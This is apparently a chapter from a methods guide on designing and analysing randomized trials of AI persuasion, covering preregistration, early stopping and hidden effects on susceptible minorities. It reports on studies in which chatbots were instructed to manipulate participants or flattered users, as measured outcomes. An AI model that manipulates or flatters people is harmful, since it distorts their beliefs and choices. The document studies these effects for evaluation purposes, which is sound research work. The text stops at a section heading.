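Suppose another team runs the same trial with a chatbot that has no effect, then reports whichever outcome is significant. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, at least one outcome will be significant in about 21% of such trials, instead of 5%. Choosing among the variations as well would raise the rate further, yet readers would see only one P value. The team could do this without being dishonest, because signatures and donations are both sensible measures of persuasion, and whichever was significant can easily look like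 the natural choice afterwards.

Even with a single outcome, researchers can choose how to score it. In Google DeepMind's manipulation trial, Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to 100. Someone who began at 60 had to reach 80, while someone who began at 90 needed only 95. A move from 40 to exactly 50 counted as a flipped belief in the health studies but not in the policy studies.

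Their paper mentions no preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the team set these rules before or after seeing the results. The AI's large advantage in investing would probably remain under other reasonable rules, but the odd finding in health might disappear. There, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

Choices of this kind often change the size of a result without reversing it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a 2026 project in which independent researchers reanalyzed data from social and behavioral studies. They reached the original qualitative conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. This is a serious problem for trials meant mainly to determine whether a difference is 1 point or 3.

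### What belongs in the plan

A good plan is specific enough that two analysts working separately would get the same number. For one study in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the researchers registered the average of five questions as the primary outcome. They reversed the scores when the chatbot argued against a claim and counted the donation question as either 0 or 100. They also listed every term in the regression: the warning, whether the chatbot used facts or emotions, the interaction between the two, the direction of the argument and the answers given before the chat.

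The preregistered outcome for a second study was the change in the rating on a single question. Analyzing the change gives the same estimated effect of a warning as analyzing the final rating, once the regression includes the first rating. But using one question instead of five can change the result.

For the example trial with a 0-to-100 slider, a plan might look like this. It assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings:

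| Part of the plan | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Second rating, adjusted for the first | Switching to signatures because they look better |
| Smallest effect of interest | 2 points | Presenting a 0.3-point effect as important |
| Sample size | 900 people per condition | Recruiting more people because P is 0.07 |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last person finishes | Stopping when the result happens to be significant |
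| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before assignment | Removing people whose answers weaken the result |
| Moderators | First rating only | Searching many subgroups and reporting one |
| Test family | One main test, with all others labeled exploratory | Choosing a correction after seeing the P values |
| AI system | Dated model version, settings and full prompts | Changing the chatbot until it persuades |

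Researchers need to choose the smallest effect of interest with particular care. Where a field has no benchmarks, the 2026 guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which they call conservative. That is 7.5 to 10 points on the example slider. In the 2025 UK experiments, no single change to the chatbot added as much as 7.5 points. A trial with 80% power to detect 0.3 standard deviations at the guidelines' 0.005 significance cut-off would have only about a 5% chance of detecting the 2.3-point gain from arguing with facts. The guidelines allow a looser cut-off for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

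The AI system is the hardest part of the plan to keep constant. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches both groups at the same time, the comparison can stay fair, but the estimate mixes the effects of two versions. If researchers test one prompt before the update and another after it, they can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the update.

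Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers dated model snapshots and guarantee them for the length of a study. Providers can also change their default settings, which Hackenburg and colleagues used for all model settings in the petition trials. Researchers can protect against such changes by recording the actual values, running all conditions at the same time and deciding in advance whether an update will pause recruitment.

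### Looking at the results early

Suppose researchers check the data five times as people join the trial, and stop as soon as P falls below 0.05. If the chatbot has no effect, they will still report an effect 14% of the time. The estimate drifts by chance as the data come in, and the researchers stop the first time it crosses the cut-off, even if more data would have brought it back. With unlimited participants and checks, they are certain to get a significant result eventually.

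Sequential designs allow for this with stricter cut-offs. In a method that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, every look has the same cut-off:

| Equally spaced looks | False positives if the cut-off is always 0.05 | Cut-off that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different pattern in 1979, with very strict early cut-offs and a final one close to the usual level. With five looks, the cut-off is about 0.001 at the second look and 0.041 at the last. To keep 80% power, a trial may need up to about 3% more people than one with a single look, compared with 23% more under Pocock's method. If the effect turns out to be large, either design can finish with far fewer participants.

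Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. If researchers in the example trial take the first of five looks after 180 people per condition, Pocock's cut-off lets them stop only if the estimated effect is at least 3.8 points. If the true effect is 2 points, any trial that stops at that look with an estimate in the right direction will overstate the effect, with an estimate at least 1.9 times the true value. Sequential designs control false positives, but the estimates need a further adjustment to correct this exaggeration.

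Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results doesn't raise the false-positive rate. For example, a team can recruit until its budget runs out, as long as nobody looks at the effect before deciding to continue. The 2026 guidelines ask for stopping rules based on data quality, such as pausing recruitment when dropout or suspiciously fast answers pass a threshold. These rules are also safe because they don't depend on the effect.

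### What happens to plans in practice

Chen, Kalla and Le preregistered both of their experiments on frontier models but had to depart from the plans. For the second experiment, they had planned a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that a model is equally persuasive on every topic and gives more precise estimates more weight. Because the effects differed so much between topics, they reported a random-effects analysis instead. They explain the change in a footnote and say that the results were robust to the choice of analysis.

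The switch made their evidence look weaker. It gave Claude's pooled effect a standard error of 5.1 points, whereas the planned method would have given one below 1.4 points, the standard error for the minimum wage alone. Researchers looking for a clear ranking would have kept the planned method. But the switch also changed the question from how large the effect was on the topics tested to how large it is on topics in general.

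In the first experiment, a blank page replaced the minimum-wage video, which forced another departure from the preregistered plan. The researchers moved the people who saw the blank page into the placebo group, which was sensible because the page contained no argument.

Their plan for that experiment specified a yes-or-no measure of support, derived from the five-point scale. On the minimum wage in August, Grok 4 came last on the five-point scale, but GPT-4.1 came last on the yes-or-no measure. The conclusion that Grok was "consistently the least persuasive" therefore doesn't hold for the planned measure.

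Researchers can also run analyses beyond their preregistered plan without breaking it. To explain their results, Chen, Kalla and Le picked pairs of conditions that showed the differences they had already found, such as GPT-5 with each prompt. They had an AI model suggest explanations from samples of those conversations, then looked for the suggested strategies in all 4,790 conversations. This meant they tested the explanations on data that included the conversations used to generate them. The researchers say this analysis was exploratory and not preregistered, so readers know to treat the link between calls to action and persuasion as a hypothesis to test further.

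Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three of their 2025 UK experiments and state which analyses were planned and which were exploratory. In their 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders, they specified in advance 14 characteristics that might affect the AI's advantage. Because they did, readers know that the two characteristics with significant effects after correction were among 14 tested.

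### Does preregistration change results?

Evidence from economics suggests that the details of the plan matter more than registration itself. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading journals for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant. Preregistered and unregistered trials had similar patterns of results, but preregistered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer signs of p-hacking. These trials may have had more careful researchers to begin with, but the result makes sense because a vague registration leaves most analysis choices open.

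Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Another disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses. These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, and practice may have improved since.

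Registered reports go further by having a journal review the plan before researchers collect data. Reviewers can demand a larger sample or a better outcome measure, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose the format for replications and for ideas they doubt, but a success rate of 96% is hard to believe when so many trials have low power.

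The drawback for AI trials is that new models may come out while reviewers are still considering the plan. Researchers could register a rule for choosing the model, such as each company's most capable public model on the day recruitment starts, and add the exact version then.

### Small, mistaken and missing trials

A preregistered trial can still have only 24 participants, and a careful plan to measure opinions won't show how a chatbot affects behavior. The 2026 guidelines therefore also ask researchers to name one primary outcome, justify the sample size, test the results with and without exclusions, and record departures from the plan as they happen. Researchers who change the primary outcome should report both the original and the new one. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

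A preregistered plan also won't catch mistakes in the analysis. Akbulut and colleagues revised their correlations between manipulative techniques and outcomes after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The guidelines cite an estimate that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. Sharing data and code at least lets other people find these errors.

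Some trials are never published. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with specialists, nine were published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. In most fields, the missing studies tend to be those that found no effect. In research on dangerous uses of AI, the missing studies could instead be those that found large effects, because a study showing that a model greatly helps an attacker would be the most sensitive to publish. A public registration would reveal that such a study exists, but not its result.

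STREAM, a reporting standard, offers a partial solution. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with 23 experts for the reports that companies publish about new models (*STREAM (ChemBio)*). It mainly covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, but much of it would apply to both. Under the standard, companies can leave out dangerous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

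STREAM also asks companies to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and notable disagreements about what the results mean. It asks them to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. In an uplift trial, a company could register the rise in novices' success rate that the trial must rule out, such as 10 percentage points. Otherwise, it could choose that figure after seeing the result.

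## Can a small average hide large effects on some people?

Yes, because very different patterns of individual effects can have nearly the same average. Here are four ways to get an average effect of about 2 points on the opinion slider:

| Who moves | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 2 points | 1.00 × 2 | 2.0 |
| 5% move 20 points, the rest move 1 point | 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 | 1.95 |
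| 10% move 20 points, the rest don't move | 0.10 × 20 | 2.0 |
| 15% move 20 points, 5% move 20 points the other way, the rest don't move | 0.15 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 | 2.0 |

In the second row, one person in twenty accounts for just over half of the average. A larger trial would measure the average more precisely but still couldn't distinguish between these rows. The difference matters a great deal if the outcome is a loss of wellbeing, because a loss of 2 points for everyone might be tolerable, but a loss of 20 points for one person in ten probably wouldn't be.

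A large average effect is harder to explain by large effects on a few people. Suppose nobody moves by more than 50 points after one chat. To produce the average effect of 9.4 points in the 2025 UK trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI must have moved at least 19% of people (9.4 ÷ 50). But the 0.43 points that personalization added could have come from 1% of people. Large effects on a few people are therefore hardest to rule out when the average is small, as it is for most differences between chatbots and for effects that remain after months.

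### What a trial can say without knowing who is susceptible

Suppose that 30% of people support a policy after a neutral chat and 33% support it after a persuasive one. The persuasive chat won some people over, meaning that they support the policy but would not have done so after the neutral chat. It may also have driven some people away. The share won over minus the share driven away must equal 3%, but many pairs of numbers satisfy that. These are the two extremes:

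| | Least movement | Most movement |
|---|---|---|
| Support the policy after either chat | 30% | 0% |
| Won over | 3% | 33% |
| Driven away | 0% | 30% |
| Support it after neither chat | 67% | 37% |

Only 30% of people would have supported the policy without the chat, so the chat can't drive away more than 30%. Only 33% support the policy after the chat, so it can't win over more than 33%. Because support rises by 3 points, the share won over must be 3 points larger than the share driven away. The share won over therefore lies between 3% and 33%, and the share driven away between 0% and 30%. These ranges don't shrink as the trial grows, unlike a confidence interval.

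The ranges are narrower when few people take the action. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 11.0% of people gave up bonus money for a supplement after talking with an AI told to manipulate them, compared with 9.7% of those who read cards. Ignoring sampling error, between 1.3% and 11.0% of people would have paid after talking with the AI but not after reading the cards, and between 0% and 9.7% would have done the reverse. So the difference of about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, could hide effects on up to a fifth of participants, with about half of them affected in each direction.

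Information collected before the chat can narrow the ranges much further. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people for whom a treatment makes a yes-or-no outcome worse. Researchers divide participants by their characteristics, calculate the limits within each group and average them. In each group:

*largest share driven away = the smaller of (support after the neutral chat) and (100% − support after the persuasive chat)*

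Suppose the researchers also asked people for their position before the chat:

| Position before the chat | Share of sample | Support after neutral chat | Support after persuasive chat | Largest share driven away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 30% | 93% | 96% | 4% |
| Non-supporter | 70% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 33% | 3.3% |

The overall results are the same as before, but the chat can now have driven away at most 3.3% of people instead of 30%, and it won over between 3% and 6.3%. The limits are tighter because people's earlier positions strongly predict their later ones. Almost everyone who supported the policy earlier still supports it after the persuasive chat, so the chat can have driven away few of them.

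The lower limit can also rise. If support among the initial supporters had fallen from 93% to 90%, the chat must have led at least 3% of them, or 0.9% of the sample, to withdraw their support. Kallus proves that the two limits are equal only when people with the same characteristics all give the same answer in at least one of the conditions, which practically never happens.

In a real trial, researchers must estimate support in each group, and those estimates can be poor when there are many characteristics. Kallus provides a method whose limits remain valid even when most of these estimates are wrong, though the limits are wider than necessary.

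The share of people with large effects is harder to determine when the outcome is a slider rating. Kallus extends the limits on this share to numerical outcomes, but they are wide in the running example, where the average effect is 6 points and the standard deviation is 25. If ratings follow a bell curve, anywhere from 0% to 78% of people could have moved by 20 points or more. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, grouping people by their first rating lowers the upper limit only to about 64%.

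### Why counting the people who moved doesn't work

Counting how many people gave a higher or lower rating after the chat doesn't show how many it persuaded in each direction, because people give inconsistent answers even when nothing has changed their minds. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, about a quarter of people would answer at least 10 points lower the second time, and another quarter at least 10 points higher, without any persuasion. If the chat then raised everyone's rating by exactly 6 points, about 16% would still answer at least 10 points lower than before.

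Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) reports that when people tried to persuade each other, about 30% of the attempts succeeded and about 11% seemed to backfire. The researchers also asked 500 people for their opinions twice without giving them a persuasive message, and they concluded that the 11% was indistinguishable from measurement error. Without this comparison group, the apparent backfires could have been mistaken for real ones.

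The same inconsistency affects the limits on yes-or-no outcomes. Some of the 3.3% who might have been driven away could be people who answer almost at random and would have answered differently for reasons unrelated to the chat.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

If a chat moves some people much more than others, their ratings should usually spread out. Researchers can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of ratings after the persuasive and neutral chats. An identical effect on everyone would not change the standard deviation.

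But a susceptible minority changes the spread very little. In the second row of the first table, 5% of people move 20 points and the rest move 1 point, so the variance of the effects is 0.05 × 0.95 × 19², or about 17. Suppose ratings after the neutral chat have a standard deviation of 28, and so a variance of 784. If susceptible people are no more or less favorable to the policy than anyone else, the variances add up to 801, and the standard deviation rises from 28 to 28.3.

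That is an increase of 1.1%. For ratings that follow a bell curve, the ratio of two standard deviations has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of people per condition. For 80% power at the 5% level, the increase must be 2.80 standard errors, so n is (2.80 ÷ 0.0108)², or about 67,000. Detecting the average effect of 1.95 points would take only about 3,200. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

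| Assumption | People per condition |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 28 | 67,000 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 25 | 43,000 |
| Ratings spread evenly over the slider, standard deviation 28 | 27,000 |
| As in the first row, but comparing only the variation that the first rating doesn't predict (correlation 0.8) | 9,000 |

Removing the variation that people started with helps a lot, because the extra 17 units of variance are then compared with 282 instead of 784. But 9,000 is optimistic, since many people don't change their rating at all and the few who change it a lot make the standard deviation harder to measure.

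The calculation also assumes that susceptibility is unrelated to opinion, a problem that even an unlimited sample wouldn't solve. If the susceptible 5% would have rated the policy about 9 points below the average after a neutral chat, the chat being tested pulls them towards everyone else by just enough to cancel the extra variance, and the standard deviation doesn't change. If they start 20 points below the average, the standard deviation falls to 27.6.

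Equal spreads are therefore weak evidence that the effect is the same for everyone. If the spreads differ, the effects on the ratings must vary, but we can't tell by how much. For example, if the standard deviations are 28 and 28.3 points, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 0.3 points (their difference) to 56.3 (their sum).

### The case that people respond alike

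The overall results can't show whether a small average hides large effects on some people, so researchers compare groups that they can identify. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) uses such comparisons to argue that facts and arguments move people in the intended direction by a similar, small amount, whatever their party, age, race, sex or education. A typical effect is about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats and Republicans remain far apart, but their opinions shift in parallel.

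In its strong form, the claim is that the effect is exactly the same for everyone. Coppock admits that this is false, since a large enough experiment could distinguish an effect of 3 percentage points among Democrats from one of 5 among Republicans. But he thinks such differences are rarely important in politics. The weaker claim is that arguments don't backfire by pushing one group towards a view and another group away from it. There was no backfire in any of the book's experiments, although other researchers have reported some.

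Coppock makes an exception for messages about who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress favor a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A chatbot that mentions a policy's backers could therefore move Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions, even if its arguments don't.

Effects described as "parallel" can still differ considerably in size, as one of Coppock's own examples shows. In a sample recruited online, an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul increased support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference of 0.59 points (standard error 0.25) is statistically significant and equivalent to about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, though Coppock calls it mild. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats,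 so the effect among Republicans was almost three times as large. The op-ed still moved both parties in the same direction, as the weak form predicts.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with the same design, run on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. The ads changed ratings of candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers found no large differences in effect between parties, between contested and safe states, or between attack ads and positive ones. They concluded that the small average did not conceal large effects in opposite directions.

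They also note that if only the statistically significant results had been published, readers would have seen one large effect in the intended direction and three in the wrong direction. Readers might then have invented theories about what made those ads or weeks special. With samples of 1,000 or 2,000, chance alone could produce that pattern.

These experiments rule out differences between groups that are large in absolute terms, but not ones that are large relative to the average effect. The effect on candidate ratings was 0.035 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035, so the true difference could be 0.10 points, twice the average effect. The effect on voting intentions had an estimated standard deviation of 2 percentage points between experiments, almost three times its average. Two percentage points is small for a campaign, but a difference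 of that size between two chatbots would interest researchers.

Groups can also have equal average effects when each contains a small minority of people who are strongly affected. If 5% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans moved by 20 points and everyone else moved by 1, the average effect would be the same in both parties.

### The case for a susceptible minority

Researchers have tried to measure how social media affects each teenager. Their average results are close to zero, but some suspect that the average describes hardly anyone. *Social media use and adolescents’ self-esteem* (Valkenburg and colleagues, 2021) estimated a separate association between social media use and self-esteem for each adolescent. For 88%, it was zero or very small, between −0.10 and 0.10 on a standardized scale. It was positive for 4% and negative for 8%, and the most negative was −0.21.

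For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked teenagers six times a day for a week how they felt. After passive use of social media, such as scrolling, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. *Person-Specific Media Effects*, which summarizes this line of research, reports that individual effects on wellbeing ranged from −0.30 to 0.35 and that the average effect matched only a small minority of people.

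The same could be true of chatbots. Most people might use one for recipes and emails with no effect on their mood, while a few who are lonely or distressed, or who talk with it for hours a day, become much worse off. Suppose 1% of users lose 20 points of wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody else is affected. The average loss is 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 25, a trial would need about 245,000 people per condition to detect that loss, even though a product with 100 million users would harm a million of them.

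The social media studies show that such a pattern is conceivable, but they are much weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial because nobody randomized when the teenagers opened an app. A teenager who scrolls when already unhappy will show a negative association between scrolling and happiness even if scrolling does no harm.

Sampling error also makes people look more different than they are. Six questions a day for a week give at most 42 answers per person, and a correlation based on 42 answers has a standard error of about 0.16. If the true association were zero for everyone, more than half of these correlations would fall outside the range from −0.10 to 0.10. Statistical models that pool data across people reduce this error, but some people may still appear to be in the minority only because of it.

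A follow-up, *Changing or stable?*, compared two three-week studies of the same adolescents, held six months apart with a COVID-19 lockdown in between. The individual effects changed for about half to two thirds of them. For self-esteem and wellbeing, their ranking from most to least affected was also not very stable. Susceptibility may vary with a person's circumstances, or the estimates may have been too noisy to repeat. Either way, a label of "susceptible" from one month would be a poor guide to the next.

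Johannes and colleagues (2024), who also estimated an average association near zero, recommend that researchers either look for characteristics that systematically explain the variation or commit fully to studying single individuals. Researchers running trials of persuasive AI have mostly looked for such characteristics.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Coppock's evidence is about the average opinions of large groups after a single message, whereas the social media research is about individuals' feelings during repeated use. A chatbot could shift every group's view of a tax by about the same amount and still harm the mental health of a few heavy users.

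### Who moves most in the AI trials?

Of the 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their comparison of AI with human persuaders, the two that significantly changed the AI's advantage both concerned the issue under discussion. The 2025 UK trials also found larger effects among people who disagreed at the start:

| Comparison | Less agreement or knowledge at the start | Reference group |
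|---|---|---|
| AI's advantage over humans, by prior agreement (25th and 75th percentiles) | 8.7 points | 3.7 points |
| AI's advantage over humans, by prior knowledge of the issue | 7.0 points | 5.4 points |
| AI's effect against a control, UK trials (initial opponents and everyone) | 15.2 points | 9.4 points |
| The same, for the most persuasive AI | 26.5 points | 15.9 points |

The first two rows measure how much more persuasive the AI was than people, so they don't show how susceptible anyone was to the AI. The AI could have a large effect on a group that is easily persuaded by everyone, even if it persuaded that group no more than people did.

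In the UK trials, the contrast between opponents and other participants was larger than the table shows. For example, if 40% of participants disagreed at the start, the effect was about 5.5 points on the other 60% and nearly three times as large on opponents.

The results for broad groups fit Coppock's view quite well. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, and in those 45 it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. People who initially opposed a position moved most, which is the reverse of what backfire theories predict. After talking with an AI, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different types of human persuader.

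But the other 12 characteristics may still matter. The roughly 6,500 AI conversations and 4,200 human ones give 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.8 points in the AI's advantage between two halves of the sample, before any correction. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, the difference would have to be about 4 points, so the study could have missed a small group in which the AI's advantage was 3 points larger, even if the researchers had known whom to look for. These figures assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points after adjustment for the first rating, as in the UK trials.

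### Is it susceptibility or just room to move?

Opponents may move further because their ratings have more room to rise. Someone who rates a policy at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however persuasive the chat is. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the result for prior agreement.

Differences in how much room people have to move up the scale could explain much of this variation. Suppose a conversation moves everyone by 12% of the distance between their first rating and 100. Someone at 20 then moves by 9.6 points and someone at 80 by 2.4. If first ratings have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28, the 25th and 75th percentiles are about 31 and 69, and this rule predicts an effect 2.2 times as large at the 25th percentile as at the 75th. The AI's observed advantage was 2.4 times as large (8.7 against 3.7). The UK figures also look proportional, since opponents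 moved 1.6 times as far as the average participant with a typical AI and 1.7 times as far with the most persuasive one.

On this reading, nobody is especially susceptible, and the differences appear because researchers measure effects in points. Coppock similarly notes that measured effects on a survey scale can differ between groups even when the effects on their underlying attitudes are equal. The difference in points may still be the relevant measure for an election, because a candidate can only win over people who don't already support them.

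A ceiling on the response scale can also hide how susceptible some people are. If a chat turns mild supporters into fervent ones, the slider barely registers the change. To limit this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support for the first part of the UK trials. That keeps the average away from the ends of the scale, but some individuals will still be there.

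Measuring behavior can also reveal effects on supporters. In the petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions changed mainly among non-supporters, while signatures increased mainly among supporters. A further check indicated that ceiling effects don't explain this difference, and the researchers suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different processes. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that researchers who looked for a susceptible minority by measuring only opinions would pick out non-supporters and miss the supporters whom the AI could most easily get to act.

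### Do people in different countries respond differently?

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between India, the United Kingdom and the United States in their overall tests, then compared the countries in pairs. India differed significantly from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed much less often. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up money, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

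Like the overall tests, these comparisons combined the AI and card conditions, so they can't show whether the AI's effect differs between countries.

The trial was also too small to compare the AI's effects between countries with any precision. In the policy studies, 1,024 participants were in India and 2,579 were in the other two countries. The AI's effect on petition signing was about 6 percentage points. Even with the two AI conditions combined, that effect would have to differ by about 11 points between India and the other countries for the trial to have 80% power to detect the difference.

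Even a clear difference between Indian and British participants would be hard to attribute to the people themselves. Participants in India considered different policies and investment funds, with amounts in rupees, and a proposal to reform farm subsidies may be easier or harder to argue for than the policies discussed in Britain. The same problem affects the election studies by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in which chatbots moved opposition voters further in Canada and Poland than in the United States, because each country had its own candidates and campaign. Researchers could better separate the effects of the people from those of the issues by using some identical issues in every country.

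### Are the people at issue in the sample?

All the methods so far can find susceptible people only if those people take part. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their UK participants through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid studies, and admitted only fluent English speakers who passed a writing test. Participants in the later comparison with human persuaders also volunteered, many of them for several sessions. The researchers caution that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

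Weighting a sample to match the population only partly corrects for the people missing from it. In the ad experiments by Coppock and colleagues, an average of 42% of those who started the survey didn't finish it, and the researchers weighted the remaining sample to resemble the country. Such weights can correct for a shortage of young men, for example, but not for a shortage of gullible or lonely people if nobody measured those traits.

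The conversations may be as unrepresentative as the participants. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a stranger or an AI they had no history with. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every night might respond differently to the same words. Akbulut and colleagues leave mental health, companionship, romance and the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research. Researchers can't ethically expose people in distress to a chatbot they expect to harm them, which limits what such trials can do.

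If susceptible people are underrepresented, the estimated average is also too low. Suppose they make up 5% of the public but only 1% of a paid panel, and a chat moves them by 20 points and everyone else by 1. The trial would find an average effect of about 1.2 points, while the average effect on the public would be 1.95. With 500 people in the AI condition, about five would be susceptible, too few to learn much about susceptible people in general, however well their answers were analyzed. Recruiting 10 times as many people from the same panel would bring in about 50, but the average would stay at about 1.2 unless the researchers deliberately sought out more susceptible people.

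## How can a trial find the people who are most affected?

If researchers can say before a trial who might be susceptible, a trial of ordinary size can often show whether those people are affected more than others. Otherwise they have to search the data for such a group or measure the same people many times. Almost no trial outside a large platform could detect a harm that affects one person in several thousand.

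### What a comparison between groups costs

Call the standard error of a trial's average effect SE. In a group that makes up a share p of the sample, the effect has a standard error of SE ÷ √p, because fewer people contribute to it. For everyone else it is SE ÷ √(1 − p). The interaction is the difference between the two effects. Since the groups contain different people, the variances add:

*standard error of the interaction = SE × √[1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = SE ÷ √[p(1 − p)]*

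When a trial compares the effect in two equal halves of its sample, the standard error of the difference between the two effects (the interaction) is twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect. Most interactions are smaller than that. If a chat moves one half of the sample by 5 points and the other half by 3, the average effect is 4 points and the interaction is 2 points. Detecting that interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

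Small groups cost even more. Consider a trial with 1,370 people per condition and a standard deviation of 28 points, which has 80% power to detect an average effect of 3 points on the slider:

| Group's share of the sample | Standard error compared with the average effect's | Smallest detectable difference (points) | The same, adjusting for a first rating (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 6.0 | 3.6 |
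| 20% | 2.5 times | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 4.6 times | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 10.1 times | 30.1 | 18.1 |

Suppose again that 5% of people move by 20 points and the rest by 1, a difference of 19 points. If the researchers know who the 5% are, this trial has about 97% power to detect the difference, and 720 people per condition would be enough for 80%. If they don't know, they can compare the spread of ratings instead, but that would take about 67,000 people per condition. If the susceptible group is only 1% of the sample, each condition contains about 14 of its members and power falls to about 40%. Adjusting for the first rating would raise power to about 84%.

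In practice, researchers identify such people imperfectly. Suppose a questionnaire flags 10% of the sample, and this group includes 60% of the susceptible people. Then 30% of the flagged people are susceptible, compared with about 2% of the others. The difference between the average effects in the two groups shrinks from 19 points to about 5.3. The trial would detect this difference about a third of the time, or about 70% of the time if researchers adjusted for the first rating.

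### Choosing the group in advance

The easiest way is for researchers to choose a few moderators (traits that might change the size of the effect) before the trial and measure them before anyone talks with the AI, since the conversation could change the answers. Testing only a few also limits the number of comparisons that need correction. This approach fails if the researchers choose the wrong traits or the questionnaire measures them badly.

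In their experiments on flattering chatbots, Cheng and colleagues tested several traits and outcomes in this way. Flattery made people feel more in the right, and this effect grew by 0.31 points, on a scale from 1 to 7, with each extra unit on a measure of favorable attitudes towards AI. Among the interactions they list, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the false discovery rate. Flattery also reduced willingness to repair the relationship more among people with more favorable attitudes, but the adjusted P value was 0.0505. The two results point the same way, so they don't show that attitudes matter for one outcome and not for the other.

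Researchers can also recruit more of the people at risk. If members of a 5% group make up half of the example trial, the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.7 points to 6.0. The researchers would have to screen about 27,000 people to find the 1,370 they need, unless a clinic or support group can refer them. People who come through a clinic may differ from others with the same condition. Because the trial overrepresents the group, its unweighted average also overstates the effect on the public, so researchers have to weight the group back down to 5%.

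Even a representative sample includes few people from a small group. Ibrahim and colleagues used a sample that matched the US census for their three-week trial of flattery, but only about 14 of the 1,364 people in it would belong to a group that makes up 1% of the population.

A trial that recruits only the group at risk can compare two chatbots for that group, but it can't show whether the group is more susceptible than other people. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared a chatbot called Carebot with a base model among young people who looked after a relative or friend. With 45 people per chatbot, it had 80% power only for differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

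### Searching the data with a causal forest

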